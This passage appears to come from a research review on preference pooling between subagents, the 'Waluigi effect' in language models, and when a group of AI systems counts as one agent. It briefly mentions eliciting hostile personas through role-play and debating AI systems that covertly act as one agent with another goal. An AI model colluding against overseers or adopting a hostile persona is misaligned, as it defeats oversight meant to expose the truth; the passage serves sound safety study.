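Linear pooling averages the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the three-outcome example it produces 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and each agent loses about 0.04 in expected welfare. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling cannot make one agent better off without making another worse off. An average of different distributions is more spread out than the individual distributions are on average, while an agent's expected welfare depends on how much probability goes to the outcomes it considers likely. Linear pooling is the same as letting a randomly chosen member decide, which is also what the random ballot does if nobody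 negotiates. So the parliament Ngo would use for values relies on vote trading to produce benefits that all its members share.

### Whether log probability measures welfare

These results depend on equating welfare with log probability. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hungry agent, which might assign a high probability to getting food. But a starving person can want food badly while thinking she is unlikely to get any.

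If we separate an agent's welfare from its probabilities, the theorem about two outcomes no longer holds. Suppose agent 1 produces the first outcome 90% of the time but prefers the second, agent 2 does the reverse, and each gets a welfare of 1 from the outcome it prefers and 0 from the other. The merged agent produces each outcome half the time, which raises both agents' expected welfare from 0.1 to 0.5. Lee and colleagues use a similar example to show that everyone can gain if welfare can be anything.

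They justify measuring welfare by log probability by pointing to how developers train language models. Training adjusts the model to give high log probability to text that people wrote. It doesn't reward the model for producing text to which it already gives high probability, which is what expected welfare measures in their framework. An accurate model of human writing gives some probability to strange sentences because people sometimes write them, and this isn't evidence that the model would be better off if people didn't. The outcomes are also usually single tokens, and a model may give "the" a probability near 1 without having any goal that concerns the word.

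A more basic problem is that the agents don't do what is best for them when they act alone. In the three-outcome example, both agents like the middle outcome most. Each has an expected welfare of −0.375 alone and −0.360 after merging, but either could get −0.105 by always choosing the middle outcome. That gain of 0.27 over acting alone is about 17 times the gain from merging, so the merged agent is not on the Pareto frontier.

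Agents with different favourites can also both gain from pooling. Suppose each of two agents assigns probability 0.4 to its own favourite, 0.3 to a second choice that they share, 0.1 to each of three other outcomes, and one in a million to each remaining outcome on the other agent's list. The merged agent picks the shared second choice about 99% of the time, and each agent's expected welfare rises by about 0.15. Each would gain more, however, by always choosing its own favourite instead of choosing it 40% of the time. An agent that already maximised its expected welfare could never gain by pooling.

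One could reply that the agents spread their choices because they also value variety. Suppose we add just enough value for variety to make each agent's own distribution its best choice. Joining then lowers an agent's welfare by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the merged distribution from its own. This divergence measures how different two distributions are, and it is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so no merger benefits any agent under this definition. The logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted total loss, which is a good reason to use it as a compromise, but not a reason for an agent to join if it could otherwise get its own way.

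Comparing a merger with each subagent getting its own way is unusual. Dai's two machines merge because the alternative is war, and subagents inside one model would presumably also interfere with each other if they didn't merge. With that worse disagreement point, many more mergers would benefit everyone, including some with only two outcomes.

Two further examples show how far the pool is from an ordinary merger of preferences:

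- **An indifferent partner.** Suppose the agent that gives its favourite 0.8 merges, with equal weights, with one that gives both outcomes 0.5. In a weighted sum, a subagent that is indifferent between all outcomes never affects the choice. Here it pulls the favourite's probability down to 0.67, and the other agent loses 0.18.
- **A dishonest partner.** In the top row of the table, agent 1 loses 0.25 by joining. If it claims a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.8, the merged agent gives its favourite 0.85, and it gains 0.07. So logarithmic pooling isn't incentive-compatible, which was Ngo's main requirement for a coalition.

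### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. For example, people have reported that after developers train a language model to be helpful, it can become easier to elicit hostile behaviour, often by asking it to play a role. Lee and colleagues treat the helpful and hostile personas as subagents of the language model.

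Each persona is described by its log probabilities, minus their average under the whole model. Two personas are opposed if one tends to disfavour the outcomes that the other favours. When training changes the personas' weights slightly, the whole model's log probabilities change by roughly the sum of each persona's log probabilities times its change in weight. So if training strengthens the Luigi persona but must leave the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, changes in the other personas' weights have to cancel Luigi's additional influence.

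Suppose Waluigi's preferences are the exact opposite of Luigi's, and a third persona has no preferences. Training raises Luigi's weight by 0.1, and the limit on overall change allows only 0.02 of that to show up in the model's behaviour. Waluigi's weight must then rise by at least 0.08, and the third persona's must fall by at least 0.18.

But this depends on which other personas the model has. If it had a second helpful persona almost identical to Luigi, training could move 0.1 of weight from that persona to Luigi. The model would behave almost exactly as before, and Waluigi would gain no weight. The general inequality that Lee and colleagues prove is consistent with this case. They also state a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no other persona loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi must gain weight if the overall change is small enough. These conditions can't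 all hold, because the weights add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi can lose any, Waluigi must lose it. The conclusion is correct if the weight comes from neutral personas, as in the example.

This result depends mostly on the limit on overall change. Developers often include such a limit when they fine-tune a model so that it keeps its existing abilities, but they also want the model to become more helpful. The more they let the model change, the less Waluigi has to compensate.

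Lee and colleagues also claim that developers could use Waluigi. They compare two ways of making a set of bad outcomes less likely when training can change the model only slightly. One reinforces Luigi, and the other draws out Waluigi and then suppresses it. They prove that, for small changes, drawing out Waluigi first allows a strictly larger reduction, and conclude that reinforcing Luigi alone needs a larger change to get the same result. The comparison counts only the final probability of bad outcomes, not any harm the model might do while Waluigi is active or the chance that the suppression is incomplete.

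The evidence for both claims is mathematical. Lee and colleagues say that "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names, and that the components in their theorems need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. A good experiment would have to identify the personas before training, measure their weights independently of the theory, and check whether the opposed persona grew.

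Another of their theorems shows why identifying the personas would be hard. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents, whatever their weights, as long as no subagent has all the weight. For example, the merged agent in the top row of the table came from subagents that gave the first outcome 0.8 and 0.4, but subagents at 0.9 and 0.23 produce the same merged agent. We therefore can't tell from its probabilities which subagents it has, or whether it has any.

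### When a group behaves as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from known parts and ask when we can treat them as a single agent. They worry that networks of AI systems could inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of the systems has. Their criterion is about behaviour:

1. Describe the group in a detailed causal model, including how each member would respond if its circumstances or the other members' strategies changed.
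2. Build a simpler model in which one agent replaces the group, with rules for translating outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one.
3. Check that the two models predict the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, for every intervention that the rules cover.
4. Check that the single agent's choices are rational for some utility function in every situation.

Step 4 would be too easy by itself, since any behaviour is rational for an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour responds to some change in its circumstances.

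A group can meet the criterion while having a goal that none of its members has. In one common kind of learning program, an "actor" chooses the actions that a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims at a high reward. But if the critic predicts accurately, the actor will choose whatever action has the highest expected reward, even if someone changes the environment. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, we can treat the pair as a single agent that maximises reward. The single agent's utility function is not a weighted sum of the actor's and the critic's.

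Whether two agents count as one, however, depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If each makes the best response to what the other is doing, they can get stuck at 0, because either would lose by switching alone. A single agent with the same payoffs would always choose 1 for both, so the pair fails the test. They pass if each chooses as though the other will adapt, because both then choose 1.

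Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well the idea works for voting. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each of whom gained from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffered from total pollution. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers varied how much citizens wanted to pollute, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in a single utility function for each country. They used 1,000 simulated interventions for training and 500 others for testing, and compared the predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels:

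| Voting rule | Error, countries treated as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments between citizens make it best for each of them to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The researchers knew beforehand that an exact translation existed in this case, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form, so the remaining error comes from estimating that function. The result for the median vote is more informative because the median doesn't maximise the citizens' total utility. A single utility function for each country still predicted its choices almost as well.

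Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country. Each dictator is a utility maximiser, so the country has a utility function at any moment, but it changes with every draw. The test also scored single predictions, while the criterion compares probabilities, so some of the large error is due to chance. Chance affects the baseline too, so it doesn't explain why treating countries as agents did worse. Ngo's random ballot would also produce a utility function that changes with every draw, unless its members negotiated a stable compromise.

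The criterion doesn't reliably detect conflict inside an agent. An agent can pass the test even if its members disagree. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, for example, a country whose two citizens have very different tastes for pollution chooses the same level as one whose citizens both have the average taste, if they are otherwise alike. Failing the test doesn't show conflict either, since the two agents with identical payoffs can fail it.

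If we know the parts, we could compare their preferences directly to see whether they conflict. We could also learn how they share control by changing one part at a time. For example, making the most enthusiastic polluter slightly more enthusiastic has no effect under a median vote but raises pollution under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to AI debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. Debate depends on the systems being real opponents, so evidence that they behave as one agent with some other goal would be a warning sign. The overseers of a debate know which two systems to model, but nobody has a comparable list of subagents for a single language model, so there is no detailed model to start from.
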